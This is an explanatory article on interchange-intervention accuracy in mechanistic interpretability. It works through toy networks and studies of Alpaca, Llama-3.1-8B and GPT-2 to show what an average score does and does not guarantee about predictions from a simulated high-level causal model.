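# How much interchange-intervention accuracy justifies trusting a simulated abstraction

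## What a person simulates and what interchange-intervention accuracy measures

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely a small, readable model matches the inner workings of a neural network. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another, use the small model to predict the resulting output, and count how often the prediction is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave an early definition in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and concluded that a higher score gives a person more "license" to reason about the small model in place of the network. They added that complex networks rarely reach 100%. How much license a score of 85% gives, and for which predictions, depends on exactly what the score counts.

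### Running a small model in place of a large one

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its weights are numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers and could in principle do the arithmetic on paper, but nobody could finish it for a language model with billions of weights. According to an introduction to the subject from the Stanford AI Lab, even the full arithmetic would not answer the questions people have, such as whether the network treats groups fairly or works well on a certain kind of input.

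Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called the property that such a network lacks simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human cognition so limited that the ambiguity could span only several orders of magnitude. The type of model does not settle whether it is simulatable, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. A decision tree with many nodes can still take little effort to simulate, because a person follows only one path from root to leaf. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition, and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it.

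Lipton's definition concerns a person who runs a model to learn that model's output. A person who instead runs a small model to predict a large network's output can calculate everything correctly and still get a false prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that such a stand-in must sometimes be wrong, since a completely faithful one would make the original unnecessary. A stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concluded that a user can then trust neither model.

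Rudin also objected that a stand-in may reach the same outputs using different features, a problem that a higher rate of agreement would not fix. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Any method that compares only outputs has this weakness. Causal abstraction, a theory developed at length in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), addresses it by also comparing the two models' internal structure. In the journal version, Geiger and colleagues contrast the theory with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. LIME gives identical explanations for any two networks that behave alike, even if their internal structures differ.

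### The equality task

A standard example in this literature is a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning in infants and other animals. The input is a row of four objects. The answer is true if the first two objects have the same relation as the last two, either both pairs equal or both unequal: (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

A high-level model is a small causal model with named variables, proposed to describe how a network computes its answer. The obvious one for this task has two intermediate variables, left equality and right equality, and an output that is true when they have the same value. A person can simulate it in seconds. On the input AABC, left equality is true, right equality is false, and the output is false. On DEFF, left equality is false, right equality is true, and the output is false.

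Because the model is causal, a person can also use it to predict the effect of changing an intermediate value. An interchange intervention, or swap, runs a model on a base input while setting one internal part to the value it has on a source input. With AABC as the base and DEFF as the source, swapping left equality changes it from true to false. Right equality stays false because B and C differ. The two values now match, so the high-level model predicts the output true. Both inputs give false without the swap, so a network could not arrive at this answer by repeating its answer to either one.

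The same swap inside a network is simple enough to do by hand. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network with four input units, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are letters from A to F, numbered 1 to 6. The four units of the first hidden layer compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, replacing any negative result with zero. The first two units are therefore both zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, and the other two are both zero exactly when x₃ = x₄. If L is the gap between the first two letters and R is the gap between the last two, the remaining layers compute |L − R| − 0.99(L + R), again replacing a negative result with zero. The network's answer is true when this final value is zero, which happens when both gaps are zero or neither is. If only one gap is zero, the final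 value is a small positive number and the answer is false.

An alignment pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network's activations. Here, left equality is paired with the first two units of the first hidden layer, and right equality with the other two. No variable is paired with the second hidden layer. To perform the swap, we run the network on DEFF and record the values of the left-equality units. We then run it on AABC and overwrite those units with the recorded values before the computation continues.

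| Run | Left-hand units | Right-hand units | Final value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AABC | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source, DEFF | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| AABC with left-hand units from DEFF | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | true |

The network's answer changes to true, as the high-level model predicted. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if every matching intervention has the same effect in both. Checking every intervention takes many runs, even for a toy network. For a similar hand-built network with three possible shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations when both variables change at once, each with its own source. They confirm in code that the network and the high-level model agree in all of these cases.

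### From single swaps to a score

Outside hand-built cases some swaps nearly always fail, and IIA reports the share that succeed. For swaps of one variable, with a set of inputs $X$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(b,s) = H(b,s)\,\right]$$

$N(b,s)$ is the network's output on the base $b$ when the aligned part takes its value from the source $s$, and $H(b,s)$ is the high-level model's output under the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers usually test a random sample of them.

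The score depends on the alignment as much as on the high-level model. Suppose a researcher examines the small equality network and pairs left equality with only the first unit. If each input value is zero or one, there are 16 inputs and 256 pairs, and the swap now gives the predicted answer on 176 of them, an IIA of 68.75%. Without any swap, the network would already give the predicted answer on 128 pairs. The first unit detects x₁ > x₂ but misses x₂ > x₁. The high-level model describes this network perfectly, so the low score comes entirely from the incomplete alignment. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which presents a method for finding such alignments, states that even a high IIA does not by itself establish an exact abstraction, though it supports the match on the tested pairs.

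*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and diagram affect the score only through $H$, the model's output after the swap. In its example, a multiple-choice question has four lettered options, and the variable of interest is the position of the correct one. A full high-level model would find the matching option, record its position and print the letter at that position. To compute the score, one only needs to know that after a swap the network should print the letter at the source's position. A high IIA is then good evidence that the network stores and uses a position, but poor evidence about how it found the matching option, a step that a person simulating the whole model also relies on. Even a trivial model whose only intermediate variable is the final answer can score 100%.

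### Three choices behind the number

In the theory, a high-level model with an IIA of α is an "α-on-average" approximate abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a family of such measures, in which the researcher chooses how to measure similarity between the two outcomes, which interventions to test and how often, and which statistic, such as the average, combines the results. A second toy network, from the 2022 paper that gave the early definition, shows how much these choices can matter.

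This network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q, another holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs true when their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The high-level model copies p into one variable and q into another, then combines them. If the base is "p false, q true" and the source is "p true, q false", swapping in the source's variable for p makes both variables true, so the high-level model predicts true. The same swap in the network combines 0.45 from the source's first hidden unit with 0.5 from the base's second. The sum is 0.95, so the network outputs false. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. The two outputs differ in six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%.

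Every swap counts equally toward that figure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) instead defines IIA by pairs, and a pair succeeds only if the swap works for every variable. The six failures here fall on six different pairs, so under this rule 10 of the 16 pairs succeed and the network scores 62.5%. Some theorists prefer a measure based on the worst discrepancy, which would register a failure after a single bad swap.

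The score can also change with the test distribution, meaning the inputs and swaps it is averaged over and how often each appears. All six failures occur among the eight swaps for which the high-level model predicts true, so testing only those eight would give 25%, and testing only the other 24 would give 100%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* makes the general criticism that IIA, though a useful summary, does not show where in the input space the failures lie.

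The similarity measure matters less in this example, but it hides how close a sum comes to the threshold. IIA counts exact agreement between outputs, so a sum of 0.95 that narrowly misses the threshold counts the same as a sum of 0.2. For language models, Chang and colleagues count agreement when the network gives its highest score to the predicted word or word-fragment, however narrow the lead. Other researchers compare probabilities instead. Geiger and colleagues argue in the journal version of *Causal Abstraction* that the right measure depends on the use, and that for safety reasons some kinds of input may demand a perfectly faithful description while others do not. Someone who needs that guarantee for a particular kind of input cannot get it from an average over all inputs.

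### Finding the variable in a trained network

In the hand-built equality network, each variable has its own units because the designers chose the weights. Networks that learn from data usually spread a variable over many units, and each unit carries parts of several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding variables that are spread out in this way. DAS takes the activations of one layer and rotates them onto a new set of axes. It replaces the values on a few of those axes with the values from the source input, rotates everything back, and lets the network finish its computation. The rotation is the alignment map, the function that re-describes activations so that the part aligned with the variable is separate from the rest.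 Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, adjusts the rotation in small steps until the outputs after swaps match the high-level model's as closely as possible. The network and the high-level model stay fixed, and the researcher chooses the layer and the number of axes. A rotation is a linear map, which limits the search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network would match any algorithm.

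Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it performed the equality task perfectly, then looked for three high-level models in it. For the model with both equalities, a search over groups of whole units reached an IIA of 0.60 on the first layer, while DAS reached 1.00. A model with left equality alone reached 0.99. A model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object never exceeded 0.55 on any layer, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data that DAS used to fit the rotation, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Even so, the gap between 1.00 and 0.55 is hard to explain unless the network computes the equalities and discards the objects' identities. DAS is still a standard of comparison for accuracy in 2026. Chang and colleagues present their own method mainly as a faster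 way to reach similar scores.

### Ordinary outputs, altered networks and new inputs

A person who simulates a high-level model may want to predict what the network will output after someone changes an internal variable. IIA directly measures how accurate these intervention predictions are, on average over the test distribution. They matter to anyone who wants to steer a network by editing its activations, and to researchers who use such edits to test an explanation.

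Most users want to predict the network's output on an input, with nothing inside the network changed. IIA includes a few such cases, because when the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that IIA restricted to these cases is just accuracy on inputs and outputs. They carry little weight in the full average, making up four of the 16 pairs in the "p and q" example and one pair in a thousand when there are a thousand inputs.

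A high-level model can predict a network's ordinary outputs much better than it predicts the results of swaps. The "p and q" network has an IIA of 81.25%, yet the high-level model predicts all of its ordinary outputs. The failed swap above put the hidden units at 0.45 and 0.5, a combination that no input produces, so the error never occurs in normal use. The trained equality network shows a larger gap. It answers perfectly, and so do all three of the high-level models that Geiger and colleagues tested on it, including the one whose IIA never got above 0.55. Anyone who wanted only the network's answers on that task could have simulated whichever of the three was easiest, or just worked out the correct answer.

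Internal agreement starts to matter for ordinary predictions once the network makes mistakes, and in those cases a good high-level model can mislead. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that the equality model describes almost perfectly, except that one unequal pair puts it into the state it normally has for equal pairs, so it gives the wrong label. Someone who inspects the activations can explain the error well using the network's internal variable. Someone who only simulates the high-level model will compute the relation correctly and wrongly predict that the network gives the correct label. A high IIA limits how common such cases can be on the test distribution, but it constrains the prediction for any single input only loosely.

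People may also want predictions about new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this the usual reason for wanting an explanation, since people rarely care about a fixed list of inputs they could simply run. In their example, a child has solved the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two relations, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. This prediction depends on the new symbols setting the existing variables correctly. In a network they may not, particularly if a trained search such as DAS has found a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used for the search.

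The small equality network shows how this can go wrong even with a perfect score. On the letters A to F, numbered 1 to 6, the high-level model predicts every output and every swap correctly. But suppose the row is A, a new symbol numbered 1,000, B and C. Both pairs are unequal, so the high-level model predicts true. The gaps are 999 and 1, so the network computes 998 − 0.99 × 1,000, which is 8, and outputs false. When both pairs are unequal, the weights work only if the larger gap is at most 199 times the smaller. The six letters always meet this condition, so no swap among them could have revealed it.

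## A price-judging language model: what an average score says about one prediction

A score matters most when a network is too large to check every swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied interchange interventions to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions in plain English, in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca is weak by 2026 standards, but the study is still useful for learning how to read a score. They compared four high-level models of the same task, and none scored 100%.

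### Four ways to judge a price

The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave the item's price. All the amounts were random, from $0.00 to $9.99. The team had tried mathematics, logic and coding problems on several models of the time and had mostly struggled to find tasks that the models did well. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly when the two given amounts were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. The team kept to those ranges because Alpaca made errors outside them and the team wanted reliable behaviour to explain.

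All four high-level models answer every question correctly, but they compute the answer differently. "Left Boundary" has one intermediate variable, recording whether the price is above the lower bound, and its output step also checks the upper bound. "Left and Right Boundary" has a variable for each check and answers yes when both checks pass. "Mid-point Distance" finds the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is within half the range's width of that midpoint. "Bracket Identity" stores the two bounds as a single unit and passes them to the output step.

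Swaps can distinguish these models. Suppose the base has the range $2.50 to $7.50 and the price $1.50, while the source has the range $3.50 to $8.50 and the price $9.50. The right answer to both is no. Under Left Boundary, the swap changes "above the lower bound" from false to true, and since $1.50 is also below $7.50, the model now predicts yes. Under Mid-point Distance, the swap moves the midpoint from $5.00 to $6.00. The price is then $4.50 from the midpoint, which is more than half the width (still $2.50), so the model still predicts no.

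The team developed Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many axes a variable occupies, to find where Alpaca might hold these variables. It starts with a blurred boundary between the axes it swaps and those it leaves alone, then sharpens the boundary during training until every axis is on one side. Alpaca has 4,096 activations for each word-fragment at each layer, so the rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. The team trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating the search at seven of the 32 layers and at many positions in the prompt.

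| High-level model | IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Ordinary answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.85 |

Each IIA in the table is the highest the team found at any layer and position, in the best of three training runs. The last column is the same for all four high-level models because each is always correct, so it predicts Alpaca's ordinary answer exactly when Alpaca is correct, which is 85% of the time.

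The gap between the boundary models and the other two is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the bounds. But the highest-scoring model is not necessarily the most useful one to simulate. Left and Right Boundary describes more of the computation than Left Boundary but scores lower, at 0.86, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aligning several variables at once. Predicting the effect of a change to the upper-bound check still requires Left and Right Boundary, because Left Boundary has no variable for that check.

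The team also tested whether the alignments survived changes to the prompt. For Left Boundary, they trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it, without retraining, on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, in each case equal to Alpaca's accuracy at the task. For Left and Right Boundary, IIA was 0.83 both when they put an irrelevant sentence, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These results justify some confidence that Alpaca uses the same variables under new wording and new prices, but not for ranges narrower than $2.50, which the team did not test.

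### Swaps that should change nothing

In the example above, Mid-point Distance predicts "no" both before and after the swap. An alignment with a completely inert part of Alpaca would pass that test, because the answer would stay at "no". An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without the no-effect baseline, which is the IIA obtained by a swap that changes nothing in the network.

Let $u$ be the share of swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. If the network answers every base input correctly, the no-effect baseline is $u$. IIA is a weighted average of the success rate on these swaps and the success rate on the rest. The success rate on the rest is lowest when all the easy swaps succeed, and it then equals

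$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - u}{1 - u}.$$

With an IIA of 90% and $u = 0.5$, the result is 80%. One prediction in five may be wrong among the swaps that should change the answer, which are usually the ones people care about.

Wu and colleagues estimated a baseline by replacing the trained rotation with a random one. If we use their figures as rough values of $u$, the lowest possible success rate on answer-changing swaps is 80% for Left Boundary and 72% for Left and Right Boundary, but only 25% for Mid-point Distance and 30% for Bracket Identity, despite raw scores of 0.70 and 0.72 for the last two. These estimates are rough partly because Alpaca itself makes mistakes. If it gave the predicted answer on only 85% of the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, Left Boundary would need 95% on the answer-changing swaps to average 90%.

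The team made a similar adjustment in its maps of the network, colouring each location on a scale from the random-rotation score to Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. On that scale, Mid-point Distance reaches 40% and Bracket Identity 48%. Task accuracy is a sensible reference point but not a strict ceiling. Left Boundary exceeded it, and Wu and colleagues note that a high-level model could reach 100% on an error-prone network if it also explained the errors.

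### The same kind of score on months and sums

Tasks with more possible answers have a lower no-effect baseline. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They also asked it about weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums. They found that Llama first uses ordinary addition to get 14 from 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February in later layers.

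The swaps were based on a simple high-level model with a starting month, an offset and a resulting month. Suppose the base question is what month comes three months after January, and the source question is what month comes one month after July. Swapping in the source's starting month should give October, and swapping in its offset should give February. The table shows the best scores at layer 18, where most of the addition happens, next to Llama's accuracy on the full set of questions with no swap.

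| Task | IIA, starting value | IIA, offset | IIA, result | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 70.8% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% |

If the starting months are about equally common, roughly one swap in 12 leaves the month unchanged. The 93.4% accuracy for months therefore implies at least about 93% accuracy on the swaps that should change the answer. Alpaca's 90% implies only at least about 80% on such swaps. Two scores less than four points apart can thus justify quite different levels of confidence in predictions that the answer will change.

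The scores for addition are low for a different reason. By the point where the team made these swaps, the two numbers were hard to separate. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is related to the neurons that do the adding, which all respond to both numbers at once in this task. A person could not reliably predict the effect of replacing one number at that point, but could predict Llama's ordinary sums very well just by adding.

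### What an average of 90% leaves open

Probability theory limits what any average can show. The calculations here treat the 90% score as exact, but a score from a finite sample of swaps also has sampling error.

Suppose one test in ten involves a price within a few cents of a bound, and every one of those swaps fails. If all the others succeed, IIA is 90%. More generally, if a kind of case makes up a share $w$ of the tests, its own success rate must be at least

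$$1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{IIA}}{w},$$

or zero if this number is negative. At 90% IIA, a kind that makes up half of the tests must succeed at least 80% of the time, and a kind that makes up a fifth must succeed at least half the time. For a kind that makes up a tenth or less, the average guarantees nothing. *Bucketing the Good Apples* makes the same complaint about global scores in general, and the formula gives its size.

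This matters more when the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the test. If prices near a bound made up half of someone's questions instead of a tenth, the success rate would drop from 90% to 50%. If no case is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the error rate can at most triple, so a 90% success rate can fall no lower than 70%. This limit doesn't cover cases that never appeared in the test.

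The failures may also be concentrated on particular base inputs. With 1,000 equally weighted base inputs, each tested with many sources, an average failure rate of 10% means that at most 200 inputs can fail on half or more of their swaps. More than 200 such inputs would alone push the average above 10%. This limit, an example of Markov's inequality, is reassuring about most inputs, but someone with one particular input doesn't know whether it is one of the unreliable ones. If it is, a prediction may be no better than a coin toss.

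People often need several predictions to be right together, for example when they plan a series of edits to a network. If each of five predictions has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 50%, so the chance that all five are right is at least 50%. If the errors are independent, that chance is 0.9^5, or about 59%. For ten predictions, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the chance with independent errors is about 35%. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that all the predictions are right is higher, up to 90%. To guarantee at least a 90% chance that all five are right, each would need a 98% chance of being right.

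A plan that changes two variables at once is even riskier, because scores from one-variable swaps put no limit on how often joint swaps fail. Wu and colleagues took each swap from a single source, even for the model with two variables. A hypothetical network could compute both boundary checks and also keep a backup copy of each in units that the alignment leaves out. It answers from the aligned values unless both disagree with their backups, in which case it answers from the backups. Swapping one variable can never make both disagree, so every such swap succeeds and IIA is 100%. If the base price is inside its range, a joint swap could insert "not above the lower bound" from one source and "not below the upper bound" from another. The high-level model then predicts no, but both inserted values disagree with their backups, so the network answers yes. A test made up only of joint swaps like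 this one would score 0%.

Nobody has shown that Alpaca works this way. The example shows why a joint prediction needs a joint test, in which each variable's value comes from its own source input, as Geiger and colleagues did for their hand-built equality network. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) made the general point in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that variables sometimes act together, and that telling two models apart can require changing more than one variable.

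### Average error and worst-case error

Beckers and colleagues start from a worst-case measure, which reflects even rare failures. They compare the outcome in the detailed system with the outcome the high-level model predicts, for every allowed intervention and every setting of the background conditions, and take the largest discrepancy. If that is at most $\alpha$, the prediction is never off by more than $\alpha$. Their running example is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to a few large-scale states, such as El Niño. A guarantee that a predicted temperature is never off by more than half a degree is very useful.

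The same measure is much less informative for a yes/no answer. A prediction either matches or it doesn't, so a single failed swap gives the worst possible result. Alpaca would get the same score with an IIA of 99.9% as with 10%. Only a network with no failed swaps would pass. That standard could be right where a single error is intolerable, but it cannot rank the four price models.

The worst case can also be one that nobody cares about. Beckers and colleagues note that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases. In their example, someone sets a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could in principle produce that average, but a heater with a fan will almost never do so. They therefore define a version that averages the error over the background conditions and over the detailed ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighting those ways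 by their likelihood. It then takes the largest average among the high-level interventions. Another version measures how often the error reaches a size that the user would consider serious.

The mixed approach is easy to apply to IIA. Suppose a test has four equally common kinds of swap, with success rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 60%. The average is 90% and the worst rate is 60%. Someone who plans to make only the fourth kind of swap should go by the 60%. The average is the right figure for someone who makes many predictions, meets the cases in the same proportions as the test and loses the same amount from every error.

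Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) study what happens when the proportions change in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. They note that earlier methods usually fixed the distribution of background conditions and then took an average or a maximum over interventions. Their method averages over interventions but uses the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. A distance of zero gives the usual fixed distribution, and a larger distance requires the match to hold under bigger shifts. The method falls between trusting one test distribution and requiring success on all conceivable ones, which they consider computationally infeasible to learn from data. They developed it for causal models with a simple noise structure, and it does not turn an existing IIA score for a language model into a guarantee.

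### Ordinary predictions need their own accuracy figure

The limits so far concern intervention predictions. Even a high IIA may guarantee nothing about ordinary predictions, because swaps that pair an input with itself are so rare that all of them could fail and IIA would barely drop.

Wu and colleagues ran a test close to this extreme. They collected 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong and measured IIA for Left and Right Boundary on those alone. The high-level model is always correct, so it predicts none of Alpaca's ordinary answers on these examples. IIA was still 0.71. The team thinks Alpaca uses the same internal mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the correct output.

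Part of the 0.71 would appear even if the swaps had no effect, because there are only two possible answers. When Alpaca gets a base input wrong, it already gives the answer that an answer-changing swap should produce. For example, if the right answer is no and Alpaca says yes, a swap that should turn no into yes counts as a success even if it does nothing. If half of the swaps should change the answer, the no-effect baseline on these errors is 50%. The remaining 21 points support the team's reading, but more weakly than 0.71 would suggest.

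The two kinds of accuracy differ widely in the Llama results. Plain addition ranks last of the four tasks by input scores but first by how often the simulation predicts Llama's ordinary answers, so a reader who used input scores to decide where to trust a simulation would choose the wrong task. Addition's input scores are below 64%, yet 97.2% of the ordinary predictions are right. Months have input scores of 93.4% and 97.5%, but working out the correct month predicts only 65.3% of Llama's ordinary answers.

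Llama always answers month questions correctly when the count stays within the year, as with three months after June, but it is right only 55% of the time when the count passes December. Feucht and colleagues also took questions that Llama answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, and copied the internal state into an addition problem. Llama then printed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. So the addition step often works, and the error comes later, when Llama turns the sum back into a month. A high-level model can therefore describe the addition correctly and still mispredict the final answer.

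The DAS scores could not have revealed this, because the team drew its pairs only from questions Llama had answered correctly. The filter is reasonable, since if the network already fails without a swap, a failed swap is little evidence of whether the researcher has found the right variable. But it also removes every case in which a high-level model that always gives the correct answer would mispredict an ordinary output, so ordinary accuracy on the filtered set is 100% by construction.

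The filter also changes the mix of questions. Of the 288 questions about months in the full set, 66 stay within the year. Llama answers 188 of the 288 correctly, including all 66, so questions that stay within the year rise from 23% of the full set to 35% of the filtered one. The harder questions that remain are only those Llama answered correctly.

IIA measured only on questions the model answers correctly leaves a wide range of possible values for IIA on all questions. If researchers draw two questions at random, Llama answers both correctly about 43% of the time. Suppose 93.4% of the swaps on those pairs succeed. The team didn't test the other 57% of pairs, whose swaps might all fail or all succeed, so IIA on the full set could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. The filter made less difference for Alpaca, which made fewer errors and which the team tested on both groups. Its IIA for Left and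 Right Boundary was 0.86 on all questions and 0.88 on correct answers only.

Ordinary accuracy also takes less computation to measure than IIA, because it needs only one run of the network per input, with no alignment or search. Anyone who reports IIA to justify ordinary predictions can also report the same high-level model's ordinary accuracy on inputs not filtered for correctness.

### How likely a prediction must be to act on it

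Whether 90% is enough depends on what happens when the prediction is wrong. Suppose acting on a prediction brings a gain $b$ if it is right and a loss $c$ if it is wrong, and doing nothing brings neither. If $p$ is the chance that the prediction is right, acting has an expected value of $pb - (1-p)c$. This is zero or more when

$$p \geq \frac{c}{b + c}.$$

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of being right needed | Expected value of acting at 90%, in units of the gain |
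|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | +0.8 |
| 9 times | 90% | 0 |
| 99 times | 99% | −9 |

The $p$ in this rule is the chance that this particular prediction is right, and the headline IIA may be a poor estimate of it. Left Boundary's 90% is consistent with an accuracy as low as about 80% on edits that should change Alpaca's answer. An 80% chance is well above break-even when the loss and gain are equal. When the loss is nine times the gain, relying on the prediction breaks even at 90%, but at 80% the expected loss equals one gain. The person's own mistakes in working through the high-level model lower $p$ further.

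A forecaster can score higher by knowing where the errors are. Suppose that, on the 288 questions about months, a correct forecast of Llama's answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point. Someone who always forecasts that Llama will name the correct month gets 188 right and 100 wrong, for 88 points. Feucht and colleagues also break down the results by the sum that Llama has to convert. Llama is right on all 66 questions with sums up to 12, on 68% of the 144 with sums from 13 to 24, and on 31% of the 78 with larger sums. Someone who skips the last group gets 164 right and 46 wrong, for 118 points, using the same high-level model and the same network.

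If each error loses nine points, the overall accuracy of 65.3% would be too low to justify forecasting any question. The breakdown shows that forecasting is still worthwhile for the 66 questions that stay within the year, where it earns 66 points. At a loss of 99 points per error, those 66 questions remain safe to forecast because Llama's answers to them are already known. A reworded question about months would not be safe, because 66 correct answers in a row are too few to establish a success rate of 99%.

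## Adding three numbers in GPT-2: perfect scores without content and partial scores with it

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses a high-level model only for the inputs where its interchange interventions succeed, and a different model for the others. Similarly, a forecaster can skip the questions on which a high-level model does badly.

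The experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It was trained further to add three numbers from 1 to 10, given a prompt such as "4+2+8=". The trained network answers all 1,000 possible prompts correctly, but the order in which it adds the numbers is an open question.

### Seven descriptions of one sum

Call the three numbers X, Y and Z. Each candidate high-level model has a single intermediate variable, which holds one number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. The output step adds whatever is still missing. All seven models give the right sum when nothing inside is changed, so they differ only in what they predict after a swap. Take 4+2+8 as the base and 3+9+6 as the source:

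| Intermediate variable | Value from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 6 | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Z | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 18 |

The team used DAS to search for each variable at each of the network's 12 layers. A layer has 768 activations for each of the prompt's six tokens, or 4,608 in all, and the main results come from searching for a 256-dimensional subspace of these. Subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions gave similar results.

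Up to layer 4, the searches could find X, Y and Z separately, so the network had not yet merged them. By layer 11 they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, the scores changed gradually, and every model except the complete sum was only partly accurate. Of the three models that add two numbers first, X + Y scored highest. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

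### Why the emptiest model scores 100%

The complete-sum model had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. It is the trivial model for this task because its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so a person who simulates it learns only that the network adds three numbers, which was the task. The model predicts that after any swap the network will give the source's answer. Copying the source's three unadded numbers into the base produces that answer as reliably as copying their sum. The score therefore shows only that 256 dimensions are enough to carry whatever the answer depends on.

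A high score for X + Y is ambiguous in the same way. Copying a separate 3 and 9 into 4+2+8 gives 20, and so does copying a 12. A high score for X + Y at an early layer therefore doesn't prove that the network has already added the two numbers. The score for X alone helps distinguish the two cases. If a layer stores only the sum of X and Y, replacing X there also disturbs Y, so the score for X should fall. In the middle layers, the models for X + Y and for Z scored higher than the other informative models, which fits a network that is adding X and Y while keeping Z separate.

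### A score that depends only on outputs

This ambiguity is an example of Muratore and Mathis's criticism that IIA depends on the high-level model only through its output. If X and Y are swapped together, a model that stores them separately predicts the same outputs as a model that stores X + Y. With the same alignment, the two models must get the same score, although they describe different computations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also defines abstraction by whether matching interventions give the same output. Better statistics would not resolve the ambiguity. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) offers guarantees for how precisely a test estimates such a score, but says they do not show whether the score captures the mechanism.

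Muratore and Mathis respond by asking the researcher to specify less than a full high-level model. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states a rule for which of them a swap should yield. The probabilities come from the network. Suppose the network is given a multiple-choice question with four options and assigns the second a probability of 70% and each of the others 5%. The four options then account for 85% of the network's probability, and the second has 82% of that share. Under the simplest rule, a swap should give the base the source's distribution over the options. Their method trains a part of the activations to bring this about and measures how far the resulting distribution is from the target.

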